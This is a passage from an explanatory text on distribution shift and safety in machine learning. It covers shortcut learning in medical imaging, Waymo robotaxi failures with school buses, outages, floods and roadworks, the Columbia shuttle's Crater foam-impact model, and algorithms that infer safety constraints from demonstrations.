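The bound is the sum of these terms. Suppose the detector's error is 1 per cent by day, some pair of models disagrees on 2 per cent of day images and 30 per cent of night images, and λ is 3 per cent. The bound on its error at night is then 1 + (30 − 2) + 3, or 32 per cent, while the true error is 10 per cent. The bound is usually even looser for large neural networks. If the family includes networks that can tell day from night perfectly, d/2 can reach 1, which makes the bound at least 100 per cent and therefore uninformative.

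Nobody can measure λ before the system is in use, because it depends on correct answers from the new conditions. Even measuring d requires a sample of inputs from those conditions. In the case of the worn brakes, the speeds and gaps are the same as before, so d is zero and only λ reflects the danger. Engineers who expect a model to carry over to new conditions are assuming that λ is small, usually without writing this down.

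### Shortcuts

A model can also depend on a shortcut, which is a pattern that holds only where its developers collected the data. *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports an example in networks trained on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where about 1 per cent of images showed pneumonia, and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34 per cent did.

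A network trained on images from both NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.93 on held-back images from those hospitals but 0.82 on images from a third source, in Indiana. Networks could also identify which hospital an image came from more than 99.9 per cent of the time, using clues such as the metal markers that technicians place in the picture. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, using no information about the lungs, gives an AUROC of 0.86 on images from those two hospitals.

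Zech and colleagues then varied how useful the shortcut was by choosing which images to include. When pneumonia was equally common at the two hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as on its own test set. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, the network's test score rose, but the improvement did not carry over to Indiana. The shortcut helped on the test set because those images came from the same two hospitals as the training images.

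Larger models have not removed the problem. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models Are Unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, examined ten publicly available models trained on large collections of tissue slides. All ten strongly encoded which medical centre a slide came from, through differences in staining and preparation. Only one encoded biological features more strongly than the centre, and then only slightly. The encoding also affected diagnosis, as classifiers built on these models tended to confuse a tumour with other types from the same centre.

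### Does test accuracy carry over?

There is good evidence that such failures are less typical than they sound. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) compared large numbers of image models on ordinary test sets and on shifted ones, including satellite photographs from later years and images from wildlife cameras in new places. For most pairs of test sets, plotting the models' rescaled accuracies against each other gave close to a straight line. A model that did better on the ordinary test nearly always did better on the shifted one too, whatever its design. If this holds for pedestrian detectors, choosing the one with the best ordinary test score is usually right.

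Accuracy under the shift was generally lower, and developers cannot use the line to estimate the size of the drop until they have fitted it, which requires testing at least a few models on labelled data from the new conditions. The line also describes average accuracy, which errors on a rare and dangerous kind of image barely affect.

Miller and colleagues also found that the relation was much weaker for some artificially corrupted images and for tissue slides from different hospitals, which fits the results of de Jong and colleagues. Salaudeen and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the straight line is partly a product of the tests. They derived the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's dependence on a shortcut, and found that most popular benchmarks don't appear to meet them. In those benchmarks the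 shortcuts keep working after the shift, so models that use them don't score worse for it.

Scale does help, since models trained on huge collections of web images handle unusual pictures far better than earlier models did. But Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, trained such models on web images after removing drawings, paintings and other artistic renditions, and the models did much worse on renditions. A good part of the apparent ability to handle new styles had come from having those styles in the training data. A broad dataset is still useful for safety because it covers many cases that would otherwise be new to the model. It offers less assurance about hazards that are also rare on the web, such as a flooded road as recorded by a car's laser sensors.

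### Robotaxis in 2025 and 2026

Waymo's robotaxis had trouble with stopped school buses, dark traffic signals, flooded roads and closed freeway lanes between September 2025 and November 2026. The documents point to several different faults rather than to missing training data alone.

#### School buses

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars stopped or began to stop for the buses. However, the cars also had a feature to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses, and they sometimes moved off again because the software had classified the cars as being in the way.

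That feature was already present but had not caused this behaviour until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. The feature's inputs included these predictions, so the release in effect caused a covariate shift that required no change in the school buses themselves. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November so that staying stopped for a bus took precedence.

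The violations continued. In a letter that NHTSA published, the Austin school district counted 19 since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter of 5 November about the update. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* gives a total of 24 by mid-January, and a delayed update cannot explain the later violations.

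At least one of these incidents had a human cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by US transport accident investigators, describes an incident in Austin on 12 January. The automated car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and the assistant answered "No". The car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

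The training data may also have had a gap, since the car would not have needed to request help if its software had recognised the signals with confidence. The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December, and the company told The Independent that this covered "various light patterns and conditions". St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator's inquiry into the repair will also look for the causes of the later incidents. For now, the evidence supports a conflict between two driving rules, an assistant's mistake and possibly too few examples of bus lights.

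#### Dark traffic signals

In December 2025 a power failure cut electricity to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop and crossed more than 7,000 of them on the Saturday of the outage. The cars sometimes send a request for a person to confirm before they proceed. The outage caused so many requests at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion until Waymo paused the service.

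The cars could evidently recognize a dark signal, but the number of signals failing together had changed. Suppose 40 assistants can each answer one request a minute. If 10 requests a minute arrive on a normal day, there is no wait. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, and after an hour a new request waits half an hour. Tests on individual junctions would not reveal this, because each junction looks the same in both cases. Waymo wrote that it had set up the confirmations early in its deployment and was adjusting them to its current scale. It also began sending the cars information about regional outages so that they could proceed more decisively.

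#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded lane on a road with a 40 mph limit, and the water swept it into a creek. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be impassable and slowed down, but did not stop. The fault was therefore in the car's response to the water rather than in detection. It may still have involved missing data, because a sensor that measures the water's surface does not measure its depth, and engineers would need examples of both shallow and deep floods to learn which ones a car can cross.

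Waymo's interim remedy narrowed the operational design domain by changing the maps and using weather controls to keep cars away from fast roads likely to flood. Safety then depended on forecasts, which can be wrong. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that on 20 May another empty car got stuck on a flooded road in Atlanta before the National Weather Service had issued any flash-flood alert. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told the magazine that Waymo needed data on these situations, probably from a lot of driving. The problem remained in November, when Waymo paused service in San Francisco because robotaxis unable to get through flooded streets were causing traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*).

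#### Closed freeway lanes

The best evidence of a recognition failure comes from roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April in which Waymo cars "did not recognize" ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones. In May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that closed a lane. The Washington Times (2026) quotes Waymo's filing, which attributes the failures to the cars not recognising the zone "and/or" giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, and more training images of cones would not correct it.

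According to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returned to freeways on 25 June. But in November it issued new recalls over closed freeway lanes, after California had barred its cars from the state's freeways (Chen, 2026, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) puts the number of vehicles at 4,488, the whole driverless fleet, and adds that some cars had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. One plausible explanation is that road crews close lanes in more ways than the June update covered, an example of Koopman's heavy tail. Another is that the update only partly resolved the conflict over priorities.

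### Shift that the system causes

Some shifts happen because people respond to the system. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to argue that pedestrians will step out more readily in front of cars they know will yield. If that is right, recordings of pedestrians around human drivers underestimate how often a robotaxi will have to brake for them, and the error appears only after the public learns how the cars behave.

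Retraining on newer data seems the natural answer, but the new model changes behaviour again. Suppose other drivers cut in more often when a robotaxi leaves a longer gap, and engineers lengthen the gap to allow for it, so that

new gap = 24 m + 0.2 × old gap

Starting from 24 m, the updates give 28.8 m, then 29.8 m, and settle at 30 m. If the factor were 1.2 instead of 0.2, each update would lengthen the gap by more than the last, and the gap would never settle. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that, for suitably well-behaved loss functions, repeated retraining converges if the data respond weakly enough to the model. The point where it settles is not necessarily the safest one.

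The way people supervise a system also changes between testing and use. Suppose a driver-assistance system makes one dangerous error every 1,000 miles, and attentive test drivers catch 95 per cent of them. Five errors per 100,000 miles then go uncorrected. An improved version makes one error every 5,000 miles, but its owners have come to trust it and catch only 60 per cent, so eight errors per 100,000 miles go uncorrected. The improved version is more dangerous in use, even though a test with attentive drivers would have predicted only one uncorrected error over the same distance.

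As a robotaxi fleet grows, its cars also encounter each other more often. When the fleet was small, a stalled robotaxi would mostly have had human drivers around it, who could steer past. During the San Francisco power failure, however, Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a street could require moving particular cars first. Remote assistance that handles each car separately may do this poorly.

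A successful medical alarm can hide a danger, just as intensive care did for the asthma patients. Suppose 40 per cent of patients with certain blood results would deteriorate without prompt treatment. An alarm goes off whenever the predicted risk exceeds 20 per cent, and the treatment that follows cuts the rate to 10 per cent. A model retrained on the new records puts the risk below the threshold, so the alarms stop and the rate returns to 40 per cent. Recording which patients set off the alarm and what treatment they received would at least let developers recognise the problem.

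## The foam-impact model used for the space shuttle Columbia

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after the space shuttle Columbia lifted off, a suitcase-sized piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and hit the left wing. During the 16-day flight, engineers used a fitted model called Crater and a related model for the wing's front edge to judge whether the shuttle could return safely, and concluded that it could. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through a hole in its front edge, and the shuttle broke up over Texas, killing all seven people on board.

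### The Crater equation

Heat-resistant tiles covered the underside of the wing, and panels of a tougher material, reinforced carbon-carbon, formed its leading edge. Crater estimates how deep a piece of debris will dig into a tile. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives the equation as:

p = 0.0195 × (L/d)^0.45 × d × ρ^0.27 × (V − V*)^(2/3) / (S^(1/4) × T^(1/6))

Here p is the depth of the damage, L and d are the length and diameter of the debris, ρ is its density, and V is the part of its speed directed straight into the tile. V* is the speed the debris needs to break the tile's hard coating, and S and T are the tile's strength and density. The constant 0.0195 and the values of V* came from tests. The exponents 0.45 and 0.27 also appear to have been fitted to data, since no simple physical law gives them.

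Engineers wrote the original equation in 1966 to estimate the damage that tiny meteoroids could do to Apollo spacecraft, and later adapted it to shuttle tiles. They compared it with ice and foam tests from 1978, 1979 and 1999, in which projectiles of at most 3 cubic inches (about 49 cm³) hit single tiles. They did not test larger projectiles because they did not believe larger debris could hit the shuttle.

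| Quantity | Validated range | Columbia strike |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | up to 3 cubic inches | about 1,200 cubic inches |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 lb per cubic foot | 2.4 lb per cubic foot |
| Speed | up to 810 ft/s | about 700 ft/s |

The foam was 400 times larger than the largest test piece. The engineers also considered a volume of 1,920 cubic inches, which would have made it 640 times larger. The foam's speed, density and proportions were within the validated range, so the covariate shift was almost entirely in size.

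### Why the engineers discounted the result

*Orbiter Assessment of STS-107 ET Bipod Insulation Ramp Impact* (Parker, Chao and colleagues, 2003) presented nine Crater calculations for six places on the underside of the wing. In six of the nine, the predicted damage was deeper than the tile was thick. The deepest predicted damage was 4.7 inches, in a tile at most 2.8 inches thick, and would have exposed the aluminium frame to the heat of re-entry.

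These depths relied on a value of V* that nobody had measured. In the tests, V* fell from 542 ft/s for the smallest pieces of foam to 208 ft/s for pieces of 3 cubic inches. For the flight, Parker and colleagues used 33 ft/s. A power law fitted to the four test values gives 31 ft/s at 1,920 cubic inches, so they may have extended the trend. If they had kept 208 ft/s, Crater would have predicted no penetration, because the foam's speed into the tile was at most 162 ft/s.

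A foam strike on an earlier flight provided one check on the lower value of V*, 33 ft/s. With that value, Crater gave a depth of 0.53 inches for a gouge that was 0.50 inches deep. But the angle of that strike was an estimate. If the foam had hit at 5.2 degrees instead of the estimated 3.2, the same gouge would imply a V* of about 58 ft/s.

The engineers then discounted Crater's prediction. In the small-scale tests, the model had predicted deeper damage than the projectiles caused, and sometimes damage where there was none. It also did not account for a denser, stronger layer at the bottom of each tile. The engineers therefore judged Crater to be conservative, meaning that it tended to overestimate damage, and assumed that the foam would stop at the dense layer.

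Calling a model conservative is a claim about the direction of its errors, and that claim needs supporting data as much as the model does. Suppose a model assumes that penetration depth grows in proportion to debris diameter, when it really grows with the diameter to the power of 1.5. For debris 1 inch across, the model predicts 0.4 inches and the true depth is 0.2 inches, so the model looks conservative by a factor of two. For debris 6 inches across, it predicts 2.4 inches, but the true depth is 2.9 inches. More tests at 1 inch would only strengthen the false impression that the model is conservative for larger debris.

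On the slide listing their evidence that the model was conservative, Parker and colleagues also warned that the flight was well outside the test data. In the Los Angeles Times article *Boeing Discounted Analysis of Shuttle Damage*, Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, who had led a 1990 study of tile damage, criticised the inference for relying on very few samples.

The engineers turned out to be right about the tiles. The Washington Times (2003) reported that when investigators fired foam at tiles on a landing-gear door at 717 to 827 ft/s in May 2003, it left only small craters and streaks. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Impact Modeling* (2003) offers an explanation. James Walker of the Southwest Research Institute measured how small cubes of foam and tile crush in a press. He calculated from these measurements that foam starts to crush a tile only when its speed into the surface exceeds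 about 224 ft/s, however long the piece is. Very thin pieces need more speed, probably because they buckle first. V* therefore falls with size at first and then levels off, close to the 208 ft/s that engineers had measured for their largest test pieces.

Crater's alarming prediction and the reason for dismissing it were both extrapolations, and the dismissal happened to correct the prediction. The safety margin was still uncertain. Investigators first estimated that the foam was spinning 30 times a second, which would make its ends move at about 150 ft/s. If the foam hit at the wrong point in its spin, that motion would be enough to make an otherwise harmless 8-degree strike damage a tile.

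### From 15 degrees to 21 degrees

The same kind of reasoning failed for the leading edge. Engineers calibrated the model for the leading-edge panels in 1984 with ice cylinders 0.875 inches across and 3.75 inches long, because they considered ice the only realistic threat. They designed the model to help choose a panel thickness, not to assess damage during a flight.

For debris travelling at 720 ft/s, this model predicted a penetration depth of 0.18 inches at an impact angle of 10 degrees, 0.23 inches at 15 degrees and 0.28 inches at 20 degrees. The panels were nominally 0.233 inches thick, so the safety constraint was that debris must not hit the leading edge at more than about 15 degrees.

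In *Preliminary Debris Transport Assessment of Debris Impacting Orbiter Lower Surface in STS-107*, Ortiz, Green and colleagues (2003) calculated the foam's possible paths. They found impact angles of up to 22 degrees on parts of the leading edge and warned that they could not predict well where the foam had hit. The damage analysts' scenarios included only one strike on the leading edge, at 21 degrees. Interpolating the ice model's results gives a penetration depth of about 0.29 inches at that angle, a quarter more than the panel's thickness.

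Nobody had tested foam on these panels. Because foam is softer and less dense than ice, the analysts concluded that it would not penetrate the panels at angles up to 21 degrees. That was the angle of the strike they were assessing, and neither the ice data nor the properties of foam gave a reason to set the limit there.

The comparison with ice also did not account for the size of the foam. An ice cylinder of those dimensions weighs about 34 g and the foam weighed about 760 g, so at the same speed the foam had about 22 times the energy. Depth was probably also the wrong measurement, because a large, soft block pushes on a wide area and can break a panel by bending it, whereas a small, hard piece of ice can dig a pit. In Walker's calculations, the stresses in the panel and its supporting rib depended on the foam's speed into the surface and the area it pressed on.

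The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *The Accident* (2003) describes two tests on panels that had flown on other shuttles. The first test left a 5.5-inch crack in panel 6, but the crack probably would not have let in enough hot gas to cause serious damage. In the second, on 7 July 2003, investigators fired a 1.67-pound (0.76 kg) block of foam at 777 ft/s at panel 8, the likeliest site of the real strike. The foam made a hole of about 16 by 17 inches. The journalist Graham Warwick reported that the damage surprised the testers. If they had tested only panel 6, they might have concluded that foam could crack the leading edge but not destroy the shuttle.

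Columbia's hole was probably smaller. In Spaceflight Now's *Detailed failure scenario released by Columbia board* (2003), board member James Hallock estimates that it was 6 to 10 inches wide, because with a larger hole the shuttle would probably have broken up before reaching Texas.

The July test did not directly test the 21-degree limit, because the foam hit at 25.1 degrees, including 3 degrees added to allow for spin that the gun could not reproduce. The foam's speed perpendicular to the panel was 28 per cent higher than it would be at 21 degrees and 720 ft/s, so foam might not have broken through under those conditions. But investigators had chosen the test speed and angle to match their best reconstruction of the real strike. The analysts had left no margin for an impact slightly faster or steeper than the one they assumed, or for a spinning piece of foam.

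The board called for physics-based models to replace tools such as Crater. *Test and Analysis Correlation of Foam Impact onto Space Shuttle Wing Leading Edge* describes one that engineers matched to the July test and then used to predict when foam, ice and other debris would damage the leading edge. Such models can extrapolate better because they represent how materials deform, but they also need valid data. One source that Walker consulted gave the stiffness of the panels as 4 to 10 million psi, while another gave 0.6 to 2.5 million. Walker also calculated that if a tile were 20 per cent weaker, foam would start to crush it at 129 ft/s instead of 224.

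### Management and the missing images

In a summary that Spaceflight Now reproduced, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives organisational causes as much weight as the physical cause, so the model may not have been the main reason the crew died.

The order of events supports this view. Managers recorded their low level of concern on 17 January, the day before Boeing analysts first assessed the damage. On 21 January the engineers agreed to seek images of the wing from outside NASA, because they could not tell where the foam had hit. The next morning, NASA cancelled a request for military images within 90 minutes of making it. Parker and colleagues' slides are dated 23 January, the day after the cancellation, so their reassuring conclusion cannot explain it.

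Managers wanted proof of a "mandatory" need for images, but the engineers needed images to prove that the damage was dangerous. As before the Challenger launch, engineers had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, whereas normally someone would have to show that it was safe. On 22 January, Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, asked colleagues whether the low density of foam ruled out dangerous damage, and one of them, Lambert Austin, answered that it did not.

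The models and the way engineers interpreted them, rather than management's attitude, explain why engineers who were worried enough to ask for images still reported on 24 January that they had found no threat to a safe return. Organisational problems affected the engineers' work too. The analyst who ran Crater had used it only twice before and had reservations about using it for such a large piece of foam, but did not consult Boeing's more experienced specialists in California. The engineers warned the manager they briefed that the foam was hundreds of times larger than anything in the database. That manager told Ham's team there was a lot of uncertainty, but gave only a spoken summary without the engineers' charts, and nobody asked a technical question.

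Images would have been useful only if NASA could have acted on them. At the board's request, NASA later studied a rescue scenario in which early images were inconclusive and a spacewalk on the fifth day revealed the damage. Staff working around the clock could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready to launch by 10 February, and Columbia's crew could have kept carbon dioxide at a safe level until 15 February. The rescue would have exposed Atlantis to the same risk from foam. It also depended on someone ordering the spacewalk, and anyone who trusted the 21-degree limit had little reason to order one.

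The failure to inspect the wing probably mattered more than the model's error, because a spacewalk could have revealed the hole without any calculation. But a preflight impact test with large pieces of foam on a leading-edge panel could have given engineers the proof that managers demanded.

The belief that foam was harmless contributed to both failures. It had persisted even though foam had come off the same part of the tank on at least three earlier flights. Two flights before Columbia's last, a piece of about 240 cubic inches had dented a cover on one of the booster rockets. That piece was 80 times the size of the largest test projectile. Spaceflight Now reported that even after the accident, the shuttle programme manager, Ron Dittemore, told reporters it made no sense to NASA that foam could be the root cause. The board credited the impact tests with overcoming the remaining denial.

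## Inferring safety constraints from safe behaviour

NASA could find out what foam does to a wing panel by firing foam at one, but many other constraints have no such test, and the people who follow them could not write them all down. *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a kitchen robot that should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. A human helper would know this without being told, so the robot's owner can easily forget to specify it. An algorithm can instead infer the constraint from demonstrations, which are recordings of someone doing the task safely.

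### The constrained problem and its inverse

These methods assume that the demonstrator solves a constrained decision problem:

maximise r(x₀, u₀) + r(x₁, u₁) + … + r(x_T, u_T)

subject to c(x_t, u_t) ≤ 0 at every step t

Here x is the state, such as a car's position and speed, and u is the action, such as braking. The reward r measures progress on the task, and the constraint function c is positive whenever the behaviour is unsafe. For the 30 m following distance, c is 30 m minus the gap. The dynamics, x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t), determine the next state from the current state and action.

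An engineer who knows r, c and f can compute the best safe behaviour. The inverse problem is to infer c from the behaviour. Control engineers call it constrained inverse optimal control, and machine-learning researchers call it inverse constrained reinforcement learning.

The inverse problem has many answers, as a small grid shows:

| Top left | Top middle | Top right |
|---|---|---|
| Centre left | Centre | Centre right |
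| Start | Bottom middle | Goal |

Each move up, down, left or right costs one point. The direct route takes two moves and passes through the bottom middle square. Ten demonstrators all go up, right, right and down instead, which takes four moves. There are at least three explanations:

- A rule forbids the bottom middle square.
- The square contains a puddle that costs three points to cross, so the direct route costs five points and the detour four.
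- The demonstrators had to collect parcels from the centre left and centre right squares, and the bottom middle was merely off their way.

If the reward and the constraints are both unknown, the constraints cannot be identified from demonstrations, because a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal. According to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, algorithms therefore generally assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that explains the demonstrations.

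Once the reward is known, the evidence for a constraint is the reward that demonstrators gave up. In an example from *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an expert takes a long route to a goal because a lion is on the bridge along the shorter one. The reward does not account for the lion, but an algorithm can infer from the detour that something is wrong with the bridge. In the grid, the demonstrators gave up two points to avoid the bottom middle square. They also avoided the top middle square, but they gave up no reward by doing so, so this is not evidence of a constraint.

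Two constraints that differ only where demonstrators never go fit the data equally well. Kim and colleagues give a condition for identifying a constraint completely. It requires as many different optimal demonstrators as there are combinations of state and action, which is 36 for this grid, and the constraint must reduce the reward each of them earns. They consider complete identification too strong a goal, since a robot needs an accurate constraint only where its tasks would take it.

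### Maximum-likelihood inference

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the constraint that makes the demonstrations most probable. They assume that demonstrators prefer high rewards but do not choose perfectly:

P(route) = e^(reward of the route) / Z

Z is the sum of e^(reward) over all permitted routes. The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that the formula matches the demonstrators' average behaviour and is otherwise as random as possible.

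The grid has 11 routes that never enter a square twice. The algorithm works on them as follows:

1. It computes the probability of each route with no constraint. The direct route has a probability of 67 per cent, and the detour that everyone took has 9 per cent.
2. It discards any constraint that a demonstrator broke, which leaves the four squares that nobody entered.
3. It works out how much probability each remaining constraint would remove. Forbidding the bottom middle square removes 87 per cent and raises the detour's probability to 71 per cent. Forbidding the top middle square removes only 6 per cent.
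4. It adds the constraint that removes the most, here the bottom middle square. This makes the ten demonstrations almost a billion times more probable.
5. It repeats the process until another constraint would barely improve the fit.

The stopping rule is essential because the most probable constraint set forbids everything the demonstrators didn't do. Scobee and Sastry stop adding constraints when the improvement in fit, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between predicted and observed routes, falls below a threshold of 0.1. In the grid, also forbidding the top middle square would improve the fit by 0.34, so the algorithm would add that square even though nothing may be wrong with it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes an alternative that subtracts a penalty for the size of the constraint set.

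Adding constraints one at a time avoids checking every combination, which would take too long. Scobee and Sastry proved that a set built this way removes at least 63 per cent of the probability that the best set of the same size would remove.

In a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 demonstrations, every constraint the algorithm found was real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal was in the bottom right corner, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even if it had been allowed. A second test used recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on a floor. The reward had already been learned from people crossing the same floor when it was empty, which helps to separate a rule from a habit, because a habit would appear in both sets of recordings. The algorithm detected the obstacle but left some of its squares unmarked and marked three squares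 of open floor.

Listing squares does not work for a robot with continuous positions and speeds. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaces the list with a neural network that estimates whether each action in each state is allowed. Training alternates between finding the best behaviour under the current constraint and adjusting the constraint, until the behaviour matches the expert's. Finding the best behaviour usually takes trial and error, during which the robot may do things the unknown constraint forbids.

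### Using optimality conditions

Constrained inverse optimal control avoids the trial and error by using the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, equations that the solution of a well-behaved constrained problem must satisfy. Suppose a driver's reward at speed v is −(v − 20)², so the driver would like to travel at 20 m/s, and there is an unknown speed limit θ. The constraint function is v − θ. The conditions are:

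1. v − θ ≤ 0, so the driver keeps to the limit.
2. The slope of the reward equals λ times the slope of the constraint function, for some λ ≥ 0. The multiplier λ is the reward the driver would gain for each extra m/s allowed.
3. λ × (v − θ) = 0, so λ can be positive only if the driver is exactly at the limit.

If the driver travels at 15 m/s, the slope of the reward is −2 × (15 − 20), or 10. The slope of the constraint function is 1, so λ is 10, and θ must be exactly 15 m/s by the third condition. A single recording is therefore enough to identify the limit. A second driver, who prefers 12 m/s and travels at that speed, has a λ of zero and shows only that the limit is at least 12 m/s.

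The inferred limit depends heavily on the assumed reward. If the first driver prefers 15 m/s, there may be no limit, and the inferred one is over-cautious. If engineers assume the driver prefers 15 m/s when the driver wants to go faster, they miss a real limit. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) shows that an unknown preference changes only the second condition, so an algorithm can estimate the preference and the limit together. But *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (2020) points out that uncertainty about the preference can only reduce how much can be learned about the limit from the demonstrations.

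The KKT conditions require only local optimality, meaning that no small change would improve the demonstration. The demonstration therefore need not be the best possible route. If a driver passes to the left of a parked lorry when the right would have been quicker, a method that assumes global optimality will infer that something blocks the right. The KKT conditions do not imply this, because switching sides is not a small change.

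### Counterfactual trajectories

KKT methods have usually required a formula for the dynamics and a constraint of known form, such as a circle of unknown radius. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, remove both requirements. Their method, Counterfactual KKT (CF-KKT), dates from October 2026 and learns a constraint only from safe demonstrations:

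1. It fits a neural network to the demonstrations to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. It trains a second network to represent c. One part of the training penalty is based on the KKT conditions and applies to the demonstrated steps, which c must allow. A further term keeps c close to zero on those steps, so that the constraint does not become too loose.
3. It takes stretches of 24 steps from the demonstrations, changes the actions at random, and uses the first network to predict what would have happened.
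4. It keeps the altered stretches that would have earned more reward than the expert's own actions, counting an estimate of later reward.
5. It trains c to be positive, on average, along these stretches.

A proof by contradiction justifies the fourth step. If an altered stretch earned more reward and satisfied the constraint, the expert could have done better by following it, but the method assumes that the expert's behaviour was already the best possible. The stretch must therefore break the constraint somewhere. The proof also assumes exact dynamics and exact estimates of later reward, which CF-KKT does not have. In tests on five simulated robots, between 92 and 100 per cent of the selected stretches contained a violation. For a hopping robot, however, a quarter of the steps in these stretches were safe, and training pushed c upwards on those too.

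The main baseline was ICSDICE, which infers a constraint by comparing expert data with recordings that may contain violations. A second baseline, SMODICE, imitates the expert, and the researchers adapted it to produce a constraint. Both received 200,000 recorded steps of worse behaviour in addition to the 50,000 expert steps that CF-KKT used. The table gives the average number of steps out of 1,000 that broke the true rule.

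| Simulated robot | Hidden rule | ICSDICE | SMODICE | CF-KKT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed at most 0.5 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 2.8 |
| Ant | Limit on the rotation of four joints | 82.3 | 124.2 | 15.3 |
| Hopper | Foot angle at most 0.3 | 110.6 | 82.9 | 17.6 |
| Cheetah | No farther back than −3 | 83.0 | 313.1 | 54.3 |
| Walker | Forward speed at most 1 | 170.1 | 37.6 | 74.3 |

CF-KKT reduced violations by 35 to 97 per cent compared with ICSDICE. This is a clear advance over earlier methods, but a walker that exceeds its speed limit 7 per cent of the time does not have a working safety constraint. The experiment also depended more on unsafe data than the paper's title suggests. The constraint came from safe demonstrations alone, but the robots then learned to move from the 200,000 additional steps, after the constraint filtered out those it classed as unsafe.

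In four two-dimensional mazes, CF-KKT inferred the forbidden areas more accurately than ICSDICE and SMODICE. The overlap between the predicted and true areas, as a share of their combined area, averaged 0.71 for CF-KKT, 0.43 for ICSDICE and 0.38 for SMODICE. Paths planned with CF-KKT's constraints were in a forbidden area 4 to 9 per cent of the time, compared with 14 to 21 per cent for ICSDICE. Steering caused some of these violations, since even paths planned with the true map clipped corners up to 6 per cent of the time.

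An ablation shows how safe demonstrations bias a constraint. The researchers removed parts of the method and measured the share of steps in a mixed dataset that each version allowed. With the KKT penalty alone, the constraint allowed more steps than the true rule for four of the five robots. For the ant with a speed limit, it allowed 99 per cent of steps when only 77 per cent were safe. With the counterfactuals alone, it allowed no steps for any robot. The full method allowed somewhat too few steps for all five robots, for example 68 per cent for the same ant. It can still permit violations despite being over-cautious overall, because some of the steps it allows are unsafe.

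### Errors in the learned dynamics

Zhang, Chou and Chiu also analysed how errors in the dynamics affect the simpler case in which the constraint has a known form and one unknown number. Near a solution, they proved that

error in the constraint ≤ K × error in the dynamics + smaller terms

K measures how sensitive the optimality conditions are, and becomes very large if the demonstrations barely determine the limit. The bound holds only if errors are small and each demonstrated step is either clearly at the limit or clearly away from it. It does not apply to CF-KKT's neural constraint.

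In experiments on this simpler case, one demonstration per robot was enough to fit the dynamics and estimate the position limit. For a cheetah that had to stay in front of −3, the estimate was −2.98. For an ant with the same limit, it was −2.05, which forbids almost one unit of safe ground. The ant's demonstration satisfied the KKT conditions less well, so the expert's imperfect behaviour may explain the error. ICSDICE, using the same form of constraint, produced a limit that was too strict for the cheetah (−1.23) and too loose for the ant (−3.99).

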